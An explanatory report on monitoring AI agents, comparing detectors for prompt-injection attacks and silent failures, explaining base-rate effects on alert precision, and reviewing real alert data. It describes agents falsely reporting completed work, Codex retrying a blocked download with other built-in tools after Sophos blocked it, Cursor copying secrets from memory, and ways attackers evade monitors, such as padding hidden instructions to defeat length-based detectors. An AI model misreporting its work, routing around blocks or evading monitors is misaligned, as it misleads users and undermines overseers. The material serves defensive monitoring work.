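| DeepSeek-V3 | 141 | 148 | 150 | 130 |

Without TraceAegis, GPT-OSS-120B found only 13 of the 150 purchasing sessions with wrong content. The levels and chains contributed more than the rules. With DeepSeek-V3, the full system was 96.5% accurate on the clinic sessions. Accuracy fell to 90.7% without the rules and to 70.8% without the levels.

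The DeepSeek-V3 results for the clinic imply about ten false alarms on 300 normal sessions. At that rate, the support company's 10,000 daily tickets would produce about 330 false alarms a day, almost four times as many as alerting on first-time access with a separate baseline for each agent.

In another test, a technology company's security staff attacked the company's own vulnerability-finding agent, and TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences. In one altered sequence, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the checks the report was supposed to include. Liu and colleagues don't give the number of false alarms for this test.

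TraceAegis would probably miss the email to the stranger because the chain is familiar and the conditions are loosely checked. The language model is instructed to treat a condition as met if at least one item matches in meaning, and to ignore extra items. A customer did ask about a late parcel, so the condition for reading orders and deliveries is met. The method works best where each input has a correct destination, as symptoms do in a clinic. A support desk also needs to check that the customer is the same person throughout the session.

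### Tracing where a value came from

The outside email address in the example is suspicious because of its source. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) records whether each tool-call argument came from the user's request, a trusted tool such as a contact list, or an untrusted one such as incoming email. An attacker can reword a hidden instruction, but the values in it still reach the tool call from an untrusted source.

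A list of approved recipients can't do the same job. In one of the test environments, some users ask the agent to email a contact called Lily White. In another task, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but the agent encounters a hidden instruction to email her. The list must include Lily for the agent to carry out the legitimate requests, but including her also allows the attack to succeed.

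Agent-Sentry's classifier uses 17 facts about each action, including the calls before it and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. It allows the action, blocks it or leaves it undecided. A list of known values from trusted sources settles some of the undecided cases, and a language model reviews the rest. On 5,380 recorded sessions from seven agents, the system let through 96.4% of normal sessions and blocked 96.8% of successful attacks. Without the language model, it left 3.1% of sessions undecided. Of the remaining sessions, it let through 93.7% of normal ones and blocked 96.3% of attacks.

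The system did much worse on tasks from other benchmarks that it had not been trained on. It still blocked 90.9% of attacks but let through only 64.4% of normal sessions. Users in these tasks often leave the details to a file, as in "read payments.txt and pay the bill". The correct account number then comes from an untrusted source, just as an attacker's would. The new tasks also contained unfamiliar sequences of tools.

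A support desk has this problem on every ticket, because customers write the requests. If the company treats ticket text as trusted, the email to the stranger raises no alert, but treating it as untrusted raises one whenever a customer asks for a reply at a work address. A reasonable compromise is to let agents send a delivery date to any address the customer gives, but personal details only to the address on file.

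Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own model to report each value's source, and a hidden instruction could influence that report. The system checks the report by searching earlier responses for the value. The company could do this search without the report, although an exact search would miss a phone number that the agent had reformatted.

Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that their system may miss an attack that resembles a normal request, such as a convincing fake invoice with the attacker's account number. In general, monitoring against a baseline can't detect an actor whose behaviour stays within it.

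### Metadata against content

Checking sources or arguments requires the content of calls, which many companies don't record. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much worse a detector performs without it. Zavrak represented each session as a graph whose points are tool calls. Links join consecutive calls, as well as any two calls where text from the response to one reappears in the arguments of the other. In the support example, the read of the customers table would be linked to the email that contains the home address.

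One version of the detector used only metadata: the tool's name, a hash (a number computed from the arguments) and the length of the response. Another converted the arguments and the response into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Zavrak trained both on labelled sessions from RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks, 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. No task appeared in both the training and test sets.

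| Information used | Type of classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Neural network for graphs (GraphSAGE) | 0.640 |
| Content | The same network | 0.917 |
| Content, without links | Ordinary neural network | 0.896 |
| Content, without links | Ensemble of decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.975 |

Adding content to the same network raised AUROC from 0.640, not far above chance, to 0.917. The links mattered little, since the tree ensemble did best without them. The ensemble detected 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of normal ones. The company could therefore start with a simple classifier and focus on recording the right data.

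Detection depended heavily on what the attacker changed. In one test run with GraphSAGE and content, recall (the share of attacked sessions flagged) was 0.869 when the attack altered both arguments and responses, and 0.818 when it altered only responses. When it altered only arguments, recall fell to 0.368, or 21 of 57 sessions. Replacing one file path or article number with another barely changes the embedding. The same applies to the wrong customer number in the support example, because a general-purpose text encoder produces similar embeddings for 48213 and 51960. Checking that the number exactly matches the ticket takes less computation and is much more reliable.

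Zavrak also found that metadata detectors score much higher when training and test sessions share tasks. With a different graph network, metadata scored 0.898 on a random split of the sessions and 0.640 when the tasks were separate, a drop of about 26 percentage points. Content dropped about 10 points, from 0.992 to 0.891. A classifier that has already seen attacks on a task can learn which tools and response lengths go with them, but this doesn't help it with a new task. The higher score has some relevance for a support desk, which handles the same tasks every day, but the company would need labelled attacks on those tasks and probably has few or none.

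The content scores may also be somewhat too high because all the attacked sessions came from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the normal ones came from eight. Zavrak showed that the model could not be identified from metadata, but could not rule out that the embeddings picked up GLM-4-Flash's writing style. On a second benchmark, ATBench, which has shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best content classifier scored only 0.784.

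### What table names and call counts can still detect

Zavrak's attacks mostly replaced arguments and responses without changing which tools the agent called, so even a good detector would have little to go on if its only input was the tools called. The AUROC of 0.640 is therefore weak evidence that alerts based on table names and call counts are nearly useless.

Zavrak's metadata also wouldn't show the payroll read as first-time access. They would record it as another call to run_sql, the same tool used for order lookups. The table name, which identifies the payroll read, appears only inside the hash. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well the alerts on first-time access and call rates work.

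Detectors that don't read content do much better when an attack changes the agent's actions. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested several on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions, including 5,536 in which an attacker hijacks the agent. A detector that used ten general features, such as session length and the share of calls that write data, reached an AUROC of 0.830. Adding the number of calls to each tool raised it to 0.879, and a model that used the sequence of tools reached 0.936. A detector that used only tool counts scored 0.777, and 0.788 on unseen tasks, so its performance here did not depend on having seen the task before.

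Much of this performance came from the length of the tools' responses, which an attacker can change. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each hidden instruction, the share of attacks detected fell from 77% to 3% with general features and tool counts, and from 68% to zero with the sequence model. They didn't test whether the longer instructions would still have fooled the agent. Padding a response wouldn't hide a read of payroll from a first-time alert, because that alert doesn't use length.

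The sequence model also depended on tool names. When the researchers hid them all, its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674. Replacing some names with "unknown" during training made the model more robust, so this is worth doing at a company that often adds tools.

Abbasi and colleagues give another reason to distrust near-perfect content scores. A simple text classifier scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, but each type of session came from its own template, and the token "2026" alone was a strong clue. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the compromised sessions and in no normal one. When the researchers trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, all of them scored between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance, whether or not they used content.

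The support company should therefore record both table names and content. Table names and counts can reveal an agent doing something outside its job, but only content can reveal one doing its normal job for the wrong person. A detector trained on someone else's attack data may miss both kinds of behaviour.

### Silent failures

An agent can also fail without an attack or an error. For example, the support agent may tell a customer that a replacement parcel is on its way but never order one. The session looks normal except that it is one call shorter. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success. In one set of simulated customer-service tasks, it made up between 3% and 48% of failures, depending on the type of service. Classifiers based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 on unseen tasks, while language models that classified the same sessions never exceeded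 0.65, apparently because they relied on a confident closing message. When an agent promises something specific, such as a replacement, the company can check whether the order exists, which is more reliable than any classifier.

Other failures do change the pattern of steps in a session. *TrajAD* (2026) lists invented tool parameters, endless loops and redundant actions that look plausible one at a time. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), Pathak, Kumar and colleagues collected sessions from two multi-agent systems, a stock-market assistant and a writing assistant. They described each session with 16 features, including the number of steps and tools, the time taken and the amount of text processed.

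A session counted as anomalous if it departed from the path an expert expected, called any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. XGBoost, trained on normal and anomalous sessions, was right 98% of the time for the stock-market assistant and 95% for the writing assistant. Support vector data description (SVDD), which learned only from normal sessions, reached 96% and 90%, an encouraging result for companies without labelled failures.

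The labels make the task easier than it sounds, though. If every repeated call counts as a failure, a classifier can do well by counting steps, and step and tool counts were among the most important features. A support agent that sensibly checked an order twice would also fail under this rule. Sessions with recorded errors aren't silent failures, since an ordinary error alert would catch them.

XGBoost missed 13 of 438 anomalous stock-market sessions, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. The missed sessions tended to be short ones in which the agent took the wrong path without looping or causing an error, which are also the failures that system metrics are most likely to miss.

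### Comparing each step with successful runs

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied failures that are harder to see. They used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers and the final state of the database determines whether it succeeded. In 89% of the failures they checked, the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable, often by politely handing the customer over to a human.

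Their detector compares the model's internal state at each step with its state during successful runs. The state is a list of d numbers, called activations, which the model computes just before it chooses its next action. The score for step t is

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖ / √d,

where h_t is the list of activations, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each number over the steps of successful runs. A typical step scores about 1. The session's score is its highest step score, because one bad step is enough to ruin a session. The method needs no examples of failure. The company can set the limit from successful runs alone, for example so that 10% of them raise an alert.

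The detector reached an AUROC of 0.787 on 660 runs, 64 of which succeeded. The number of steps alone reached 0.716, transcript length 0.640, and a comparison of the transcript's text with successful transcripts 0.551. In one retail case, the agent made up the order number #W0000000 and asked for an exchange. The text looked like a normal request, but the activations were far from normal.

The text comparison had scored 0.805 on an earlier set of runs, and most of the drop came from changing the model that played the customer. The choice of customer model could also affect the scores of other text-based detectors tested on simulated customers, including the word-frequency classifiers that did well at detecting false success. Those classifiers also learned from labelled failures, which may explain part of the difference in performance.

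The activation method has several gaps:

- On failures in which no tool returned an error, its AUROC was only 0.624.
- It generally did worse on confident wrong answers to arithmetic problems than on runs where the agent gave up.
- It can miss a session with a single step, such as an immediate handover, because there is little to measure.
- With the limit set to flag 10% of good runs, it caught 56% of failures in the earlier set. For the support company, that limit would mean up to 1,000 false alarms a day.

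Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a detector should rank runs for human review, because most alerts would be false when failures are rare.

Commercial model APIs generally return only text, so the company would also have to run the model itself or get the activations from its supplier. Each type of work needs its own reference, which the company has to rebuild when it changes the agent. The company also needs to know which sessions succeeded, perhaps from tickets that customers didn't reopen, but these labels needn't be perfect. When 30% of the runs labelled successful were actually failures, the activation method's AUROC hardly changed, while the text comparison's fell from 0.857 to 0.753.

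### The cost of recording content

Storage is a minor cost for the support company. If each data call and its response together take up 5 kilobytes, 36,000 calls a day add up to 180 megabytes, or about 66 gigabytes a year. For coding agents that read whole files at every step, the volume could be hundreds of times larger.

Privacy is a more serious problem. A full log of arguments and responses becomes a second copy of the customer database, and it includes whatever customers wrote in their tickets. An attacker could steal the log without attacking the database. Investigators and their software also gain access to data they may have no other reason to see. Naagarajan and Streif used only public benchmarks, and they point out that monitoring real logs would bring data-protection duties, including customers' rights to see and delete their data. To meet such a request, the company would have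 to find one person's details in free text across millions of records.

Storing embeddings instead of text has limited benefits for storage and privacy. Zavrak's version uses 768 numbers per call, or about 3 kilobytes, so it saves little space. Somebody with the same encoder could also test guesses about the original text by comparing embeddings.

A better approach is to check the content when the agent makes the call and store only the result. For the email to the stranger, the company could record these facts:

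| Fact | Value | Personal data stored |
|---|---|---|
| Customer in the query matches the ticket | No | None |
| Source of the recipient's address | Ticket text | None |
| Recipient's address matches the one on file | No | None |
| Email contains a home address | Yes | None |
| Customers looked up in this session | 2 | None |

These five values take up a few bytes and are enough to raise an alert. If the company also wants to know whether the same customer appears in many sessions, it can store a keyed hash of the customer number. A plain hash isn't safe, because there are few enough customer numbers that someone could hash them all and look for a match.

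The disadvantage is that the company can't search old sessions for problems it learns about later, such as a new kind of attack. Anthropic found its January break-in seven months later only because it had kept the transcripts. Keeping full content for a short period, such as 30 days, would cover most investigations, and the company could keep the content of sessions that raised an alert until somebody closes the case. It can keep the derived facts for a year or more, provided it treats them as personal data too, because the session number still links them to a customer's ticket.

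## How base rates determine the share of false alerts

Whether anyone investigates the email to the stranger in time depends on how many other alerts arrive that day. Suppose 10 of the support company's 10,000 daily sessions are harmful, and a detector flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the legitimate ones. It raises 9 true alerts and, from the 9,990 legitimate sessions, about 100 false ones. Only 9 of the 109 alerts, or 8.3%, point to a harmful session.

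This share is the detector's precision. It depends on three numbers:

- the base rate π, which is the share of all sessions that are harmful (here 0.1%)
- the recall R, which is the share of harmful sessions that raise an alert (90%)
- the false-positive rate F, which is the share of legitimate sessions that raise an alert (1%)

Of all sessions, a share πR is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F is legitimate and flagged. The precision is therefore

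πR / (πR + (1 − π)F) = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) ≈ 8.3%.

A false-positive rate of 1% means that 1% of legitimate sessions trigger an alert, not that 1% of alerts are false. With 999 legitimate sessions for every harmful one, that rate produces about ten false alerts per harmful session, so most alerts are false.

The detector in this example is still useful. Before the alert, the odds that a session is harmful are 1 to 999. The alert multiplies those odds by R/F, which is 90, raising them to about 1 to 11. A flagged session is therefore 83 times as likely to be harmful as a random one, but it is probably legitimate.

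### A tenfold change in each input

| Change | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Base rate ten times higher (100 harmful sessions) | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |
| Base rate ten times lower (1 harmful session) | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| False-positive rate ten times higher (10%) | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| False-positive rate ten times lower (0.1%) | 9 | 10 | 47.4% |
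| Recall ten times lower (9%) | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Recall at its maximum (100%) | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |

Raising recall from 90% to 100% adds less than one percentage point to precision. The false-positive rate has much more room to improve. As a rule of thumb, half of alerts are true when the false-positive rate equals the base rate times the recall, which is 0.09% here.

Precision can fall because the system has become safer. If the company withdraws the agent's access to payroll and fixes other causes of harm, fewer sessions are harmful, so precision falls even though the detector hasn't changed.

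All three numbers must refer to the same unit. Suppose the detector checks each of the 36,000 daily data calls instead of each session, and every harmful session contains one harmful call. A false-positive rate of 1% per call then gives 360 false alerts a day and a precision of 2.4%. To interpret a supplier's 1% false-positive rate, the company needs to know which unit it refers to.

### Axelsson's argument

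Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. His example is a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

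Axelsson imagines a small site with a few dozen computers that produce a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each. Counting every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 to reach a precision of 66%. If its recall drops to 70%, its precision falls only to 58%. But if it still catches every intrusion and its false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and its precision falls to about 2%.

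Axelsson concludes from this that the main limit on intrusion detection is how well a system suppresses false alarms, not how well it recognises intrusions. Axelsson also compared published test results with the required false-alarm rate. Several had rates between ten and a thousand times too high, and every anomaly detector's rate was at least ten times too high.

Axelsson says that the numbers of records and intrusions are assumptions, and the required false-positive rate changes with them. The support company's base rate of 0.1% is 50 times Axelsson's, so a detector with perfect recall could reach the same 66% precision with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. That is still one-twentieth of the 1% rate in the example.

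The argument also depends on how people react to false alarms. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring all alarms if most were false, even when there was time to investigate each one. There were no experiments on this in computer security at the time, but studies in power stations, paper mills and ships seemed to indicate that most operators lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms are false.

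### Test sets with too many attacks

Tests of agent detectors usually understate the share of false alerts because their data contain far more attacks than a company would encounter. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The share was about 50% for TraceAegis, 39% for Agent-Sentry and 86% for Zavrak's main benchmark. None of the evaluations varied this share, and six didn't test on data from a second source. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed better evaluations.

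Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Zavrak's tree ensemble has a recall of 92.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%. When attacks make up 86% of sessions, these rates give a precision of 99%. With the same rates and 10 harmful sessions in 10,000, the support company would get about 9 true alerts and 709 false ones, a precision of 1.3%.

Language models used as judges have the same problem. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested whether such judges can detect hidden intentions in other models' output. GPT-4.1's precision was high only when hidden intentions were common, and it fell sharply when they made up 5% of cases.

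AUROC does not change with the share of sessions that are attacked, so it can't reveal the problem either. Abbasi and colleagues demonstrated this on AgentDrift with the detector that combines general features and tool counts, which had an AUROC of 0.879. This means that, on average, 12.1% of legitimate sessions score higher than an attacked one. If 2% of sessions are attacked, there are 49 legitimate sessions for each attacked one, and about six of them score higher. At the support company's base rate of 0.1%, there are 999 legitimate sessions for each attacked one, and about 121 of them score higher.

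The researchers set the alert limit so that the detector flagged 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data. On the test data it flagged 77.1% of attacked sessions and 19.2% of legitimate ones. In 1,000 sessions with a 2% attack rate, this means:

- 20 attacked sessions, which produce about 15 true alerts
- 980 legitimate sessions, which produce about 188 false alerts

At a 2% attack rate, the precision is 0.076, with 12 false alerts for every true one. At a 0.1% attack rate, it falls to 0.004. The sequence model's AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.936, but its precision at a 2% attack rate was three times as high, at 0.238. It flagged just 4.5% of legitimate sessions, although its recall was also lower, at 68%.

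Precision also depends on which legitimate sessions are in the test. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", legitimate sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. The combined detector flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of ordinary legitimate sessions. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 when all the legitimate sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when they were all hard negatives. A support company will get difficult cases more often during a product recall or a storm than in a quiet week, so it should measure its false-positive rate in both periods.

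Even a detector that raises no false alerts in a test may raise many in use. The text classifier flagged none of the 825 legitimate AgentDrift sessions, but with so few sessions, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, the support company would get 40 false alerts a day and about eight true ones. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a test needs about 30,000 legitimate sessions with no false alerts. Few benchmarks are that large, but the support company handles 30,000 tickets in three days, nearly all of them legitimate.

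### Unfamiliar tools and benchmarks

A false-positive rate measured in a test can also change when agents get new tools. To measure this, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of more and more of the 103 tools in their test data, so that the detectors had to treat them as unknown:

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
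|---|---|---|---|---|
| General features only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| General features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| Sequence model trained with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5% to 7% | 5% to 7% |

Without dropout, the detector that performed best on familiar tools performed worst on unfamiliar ones. The rankings switched when roughly half of the tool calls used known tools. If the support company replaced all its agents' tools at once, a false-positive rate of 74% would produce about 7,400 false alerts on the first day.

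The reversal came mainly from inputs that were absent from the detectors' training data. The sequence model represents each tool by a learned list of numbers, with one extra list for unknown tools. No training session contained an unknown tool, so the model never learned useful values for that list. The detector with tool counts gives a session with only unknown tools a count of zero for every known tool, which adds the same amount to each such session's score and pushes it towards "attack".

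Dropout solves this by hiding some inputs during training. For the sequence model, the researchers replaced one tool name in five with "unknown", so the model learned to handle missing names. They also trained detectors on four of AgentDrift's five domains, such as banking and email, and tested them on the fifth, where every tool was new. The sequence model went from better than the tool-count detector to worse in four of the five domains without dropout, and in none with it. Dropout also brought the tool-count detector almost level with the one that used only general features. The results may not apply everywhere, because a similar test on recorded AgentDojo runs didn't consistently reproduce the reversal between those two detectors.

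Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo. At its usual threshold, the detector that used tool counts flagged 22.4% of legitimate sessions and 22.5% of compromised ones. When these two rates are equal, precision equals the base rate, so an alert provides no information about whether a session is compromised. Detectors of the same types trained on AgentDojo itself scored between 0.741 and 0.996, so the sessions did contain differences that a detector could learn.

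One detector, AlignmentCheck, worked on both benchmarks. It is part of Meta's LlamaFirewall software and prompts a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. The model gets the user's request and the agent's actions but not the tools' responses, so it never reads the attacker's text. Abbasi and colleagues didn't train AlignmentCheck on either benchmark. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo.

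The detector's alerts would still be mostly false at a 2% attack rate. It flagged 90% of compromised sessions and 17.3% of legitimate ones, so its precision would be 0.096. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, it flagged only 3.8% of legitimate AgentDojo sessions, for a precision of 0.320, but 31.3% of legitimate AgentDrift sessions, for a precision of 0.054. A company therefore can't assume that its own false-positive rate will match a benchmark's, even for a detector that needs no training. The AgentDojo results may also be a little optimistic, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on that benchmark.

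AlignmentCheck checks every step and flags a session if it flags any step, so longer sessions are more likely to raise a false alert. If it had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each step, independent of the others, it would wrongly flag about 4% of four-step sessions and 33% of 40-step sessions.

### A detector that flagged report writing

Del Rosario (2025), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a language model with eight billion parameters to recognise attacks in agent traces. The model answered 74% of multiple-choice questions about security correctly. Del Rosario then gave it 30 traces, half of them malicious, and asked it to classify each as benign, suspicious or malicious:

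| | Classified as malicious | Classified as suspicious | Classified as benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 malicious traces | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 benign traces | 10 | 5 | 0 |

In one benign trace, an agent queried a database, made a PDF report and emailed it. The model classified this as data theft. It also mistook routine software deployment for an attempt to gain extra permissions.

Del Rosario attributes the false alarms to the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. A revised prompt that told the model most business workflows are benign, and gave examples, did not change the totals. Del Rosario takes this as proof that prompts can't correct a bias from training. The explanation is plausible, but one model, one revised prompt and 30 traces are not enough to prove it.

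The sample is also too small to estimate the error rates precisely. With 10 errors in 15 benign traces, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 38% to 88%, or 3,800 to 8,800 false alerts a day for the support company. Even the lower figure is unworkable, so the test is enough to reject the model. But it could not have shown that a good model was ready for use, because a model that classified all 15 benign traces correctly could still have had a false-positive rate of 18%.

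The reported precision of 47% (9 of 19 alerts) comes from a test in which half the traces were malicious. If only 0.1% of traces were malicious, the same detection and false-alert rates would give a precision of 0.09%. A session that triggered an alert would then be slightly less likely to be harmful than an average session, though 30 traces are too few to establish this. Counting "suspicious" as an alert doesn't help, because the model would then have flagged every trace.

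### Three kinds of false positive

So far, every alert on a harmless session has counted as a false positive. In practice, people use the term for at least three different things:

| What happened | Example at the support company | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The detector made an error | A text search mistakes the temporary name "recent" for a new table | Correct the rule |
| The anomaly was real but harmless | An agent opens the product-recall table for the first time | Close the alert and keep the rule |
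| The policy breach was real but nobody minds | An agent opens a customer's record before the customer has proved who they are | Enforce the policy or change it |

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. One estimated that 99% of their alarms were false positives. But most of these alarms were what another interviewee called "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects something that has a legitimate explanation. For example, a tool may flag outdated versions of Java at a company that knows about them and has accepted the risk of keeping them.

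Some cases are harder to classify. One interviewee described a shop that sells a piece of furniture called a "drop table". DROP TABLE is also the SQL command for deleting a table, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The text matched the rule, and Alahmadi and colleagues discuss the case in connection with benign triggers. But it makes more sense to treat it as a detector error, because the alarm indicated an attack when somebody had only bought furniture. The interviewee said the team could not turn the rule off, presumably because it also detects real attacks.

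The definition can greatly change the reported precision. Suppose the 100 false alerts in the opening example consist of 20 detector errors, 70 harmless anomalies and 10 breaches that nobody minds. For the same 109 alerts, a supplier could report that 82% were correct, because 89 described something that really happened, while the security team could report that 8% were useful, because only 9 were.

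Some products already separate these outcomes. Microsoft Sentinel offers "Benign Positive, suspicious but expected" and "False Positive, incorrect alert logic" as different reasons for closing a case. *Reduce time to response with classification* (Saban, 2022) describes a similar choice in Microsoft 365 Defender. Users generally don't want to see a false positive again, but an alert on expected activity should keep firing because an attacker might do the same thing later. The support company could add a separate label for tolerated breaches. If one rule collects hundreds of them, somebody should decide whether the policy still makes sense.

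Whether an alert is labelled true or false depends on what the investigator knows. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues traced about half of the network alerts at one security operations centre to benign triggers but couldn't easily determine the cause of another 24%. A company that labels every unexplained alert a false positive will underestimate its alerts' precision if some of them were attacks.

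### Measuring recall with planted events

The company can measure precision by investigating only the alerts. At five minutes each, 109 alerts take about nine hours a day, but a random sample would be enough. Recall is much harder to measure because the missed sessions raise no alert. In the example, one of the roughly 9,900 sessions that the detector didn't flag is harmful. Someone who checked 100 of these at random every day would come across a harmful one about once in 99 days, and would still have to recognise it.

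Companies can also compare alerts with cases discovered by other means. Yang and colleagues had forensic reports on 11 successful attacks from the period their alerts covered, and found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of them. That suggests a recall of 64%, but with only 11 attacks the 95% confidence interval is 31% to 89%. OpenAI made a similar comparison for the monitor that checks its internal coding agents. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

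Both comparisons probably overestimate recall, because an employee is most likely to notice obvious misbehaviour, which a monitor is also most likely to catch. Neither comparison includes cases that everybody missed.

The company can measure recall by planting harmful events itself. It could send in a test ticket with a hidden instruction, or have an agent read a payroll table filled with invented salaries. Because it knows how many events it planted, it can calculate recall as the share that raise an alert. Researchers have long used this method. Axelsson describes a 1999 study that inserted intrusions into records of normal activity to measure how many the detectors caught.

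A handful of planted events is too few to estimate recall precisely. If the detector catches 9 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 55% to nearly 100%. If it catches 90 out of 100, the interval runs from 82% to 95%. The company could plant two a day and have 100 results in ten working weeks.

Planted events also test every step between the agent and the person who responds. An alert can fail because someone renamed a log field or because nobody reads the queue. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target, in which a new security tool detected the malware and a team in Bangalore alerted staff in Minneapolis, who ignored the alarm. If the test is to measure recall for the whole process, the people who investigate alerts shouldn't know in advance which events are planted.

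Somebody has to keep a list of the tests, however. The most persistent "attacker" in the data that Yang and colleagues studied was active on 573 days. It turned out to be a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system without documenting it. The company should also remove planted events from two other places:

- The baseline: a planted payroll read could otherwise make later payroll reads look normal.
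- The precision figure: ten planted events a day, nine of them caught, would raise the apparent precision from 8% to 15%.

The main weakness of planted events is that they measure recall only for the kinds of harm somebody thought to plant. A detector might catch every planted payroll read and miss every email to a stranger. Axelsson reports that in a large US government-funded evaluation, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors. The company should vary the tables, amounts and wording, and ask people who didn't build the detector to design some of the tests. It should also report recall separately for each kind of event, because an average depends on the mix of events the testers chose.

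Once the company has an estimate of recall, it can estimate the base rate instead of assuming it. If investigators confirm nine harmful sessions a day and recall is 90%, the true number is about 9/0.9 = 10. If recall is 45%, there are 20 harmful sessions a day and the company is missing 11 of them, even though the number of alerts and their precision are the same.

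## Alerts raised by AI agents in working security teams

Most published data on agent alerts in real companies concern coding agents, which write and run software on developers' computers. Security products monitor these computers, called endpoints, and use rules to raise an alert or block the action when a program does something typical of an intruder, such as decrypting saved passwords. Most of the rules are fixed. They were written with human attackers in mind and don't account for what a particular program usually does.

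### Intezer's 73,000 alerts

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from customers of Intezer, which sells automated alert triage. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, were related to AI. The monthly number of AI-related alerts rose by 685% from February to June 2026. Intezer took on new customers while it was collecting the data, which may explain part of the rise.

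Fishbein sorted the AI-related alerts by the activity behind them. The shares imply roughly these numbers:

| Category | Meaning | Share | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a rule older than AI agents | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Risk | A real exposure but no compromise | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise or attacker operation | 0.02% | 15 |

The confirmed attacks were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, such as a fake invitation to advertise on Google's Gemini. Fishbein traced none of them to an organisation's own agent. The emails count as AI-related because of their wording, although no agent sent or opened them.

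The line between categories is not always clear. Fishbein's examples of attacks include one in which the AI code editor Cursor copied secrets out of a computer's memory, probably while trying to fix a bug. No attacker was involved, so "risk" would fit better. The attack category contains only about 15 alerts, so reclassifying a few could change its share considerably. The method also starts from alerts, so it misses harmful sessions that raised none.

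"Critical" verdicts were a poor guide to danger. One detection at one customer produced 55% of them. It flagged Expand.exe, a Windows program that unpacks compressed files, as a sign of an intruder copying tools between machines, but the activity came from a developer's coding agent setting up a shell environment, which is normal for that kind of work. One exemption would have removed all of these alerts. Intezer's percentages count alerts, not incidents, so one busy agent can shift the totals.

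Intezer classified the alerts itself, and it benefits from a finding that most alerts are noise because it sells a way to filter them. Fishbein reports no outside review of the classification. However, the first recommendation is to fix the noisiest old rules, which a security team can do without buying anything.

### A week of Sophos data

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, published in July 2026, describes what AI agents did to set off security rules on Windows computers over seven days in June. Among the rules that blocked agents' actions, those on access to credentials accounted for 56.2% of hits and those on running programs for 28.8%, counted by number of machines. The most common rule in the credential group, at 42.6%, was against decrypting browser credentials.

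| What the agent did | Apparent purpose | Why an intruder would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with an add-on called GStack, decrypted browser data | Automating a browser session | To steal log-ins |
| Cursor wrote a script to the Windows startup folder | Launching an application called EZConvert | To survive a restart |
| Several agents wrote PowerShell commands with unusual text formatting | Ordinary commands | To hide a command from security software |
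| OpenAI's Codex downloaded a file with built-in Windows tools | Installing Python | To bring in attack tools |

In the most striking session, Codex tried to download the Python installer at 06:47:35 with certutil, a built-in tool for managing certificates that can also fetch files. Sophos' software blocked it. The agent tried again a second later with a different file path, and ten minutes later with several more variations. It then switched to bitsadmin, another built-in tool, and the software blocked that too. The installer came from Python's official site, so the download itself was harmless.

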